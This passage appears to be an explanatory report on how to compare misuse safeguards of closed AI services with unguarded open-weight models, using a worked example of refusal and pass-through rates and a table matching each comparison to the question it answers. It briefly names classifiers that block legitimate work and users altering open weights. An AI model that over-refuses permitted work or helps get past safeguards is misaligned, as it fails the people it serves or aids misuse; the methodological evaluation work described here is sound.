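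### Comparing guarded closed models with unguarded open ones

CAISI tested closed models with their system-level safeguards on and open-weight models with none added. This is a fair comparison of what a malicious user could get from each by prompting alone, because the user can't switch off a closed provider's classifiers and has no reason to add any to a downloaded model. If anything, it understates what the user could get from open-weight models, since they could also change the weights.

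A test of a closed service measures the model and its guard together, so comparing the result with that of an unguarded open-weight model is not a fair comparison of the models' refusal training. Suppose a closed model alone complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests, but only 5 per cent get past both the model and its guard. An open-weight model with no guard complies with 12 per cent. The closed service lets through less than half as many harmful requests, yet the open-weight model is better at refusing. A fair comparison would require switching off the closed model's safeguards, which outsiders usually can't do without the provider's cooperation.

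The comparison also isn't enough for a company to choose between the systems. If the company plans to put a guard around the open-weight model, it should test that combination against the closed service as sold. The open-weight stack might let through 2 per cent or 11 per cent, depending on how much the model's and guard's failures overlap. The table lists each comparison with the question it can be used to answer.

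| Closed model | Open-weight model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's safeguards on | No guard | What can a malicious user get by prompting alone? |
| Provider's safeguards off | No guard | Which model has better refusal training? |
| Provider's safeguards on | The company's planned stack | Which system would suit the company better? |

Any of these comparisons should use harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, a closed service or open-weight stack whose classifiers block a lot of legitimate work would look better than it is. A test that uses only prompts also doesn't measure how much a closed provider reduces misuse by monitoring accounts and banning users.

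Test results may also stay valid for different lengths of time. A closed provider can change its model or classifiers after the test, which may fix a weakness or introduce one without the customer knowing. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep the exact model, guard and settings it tested, but it has to find out about new attacks and respond to them itself.
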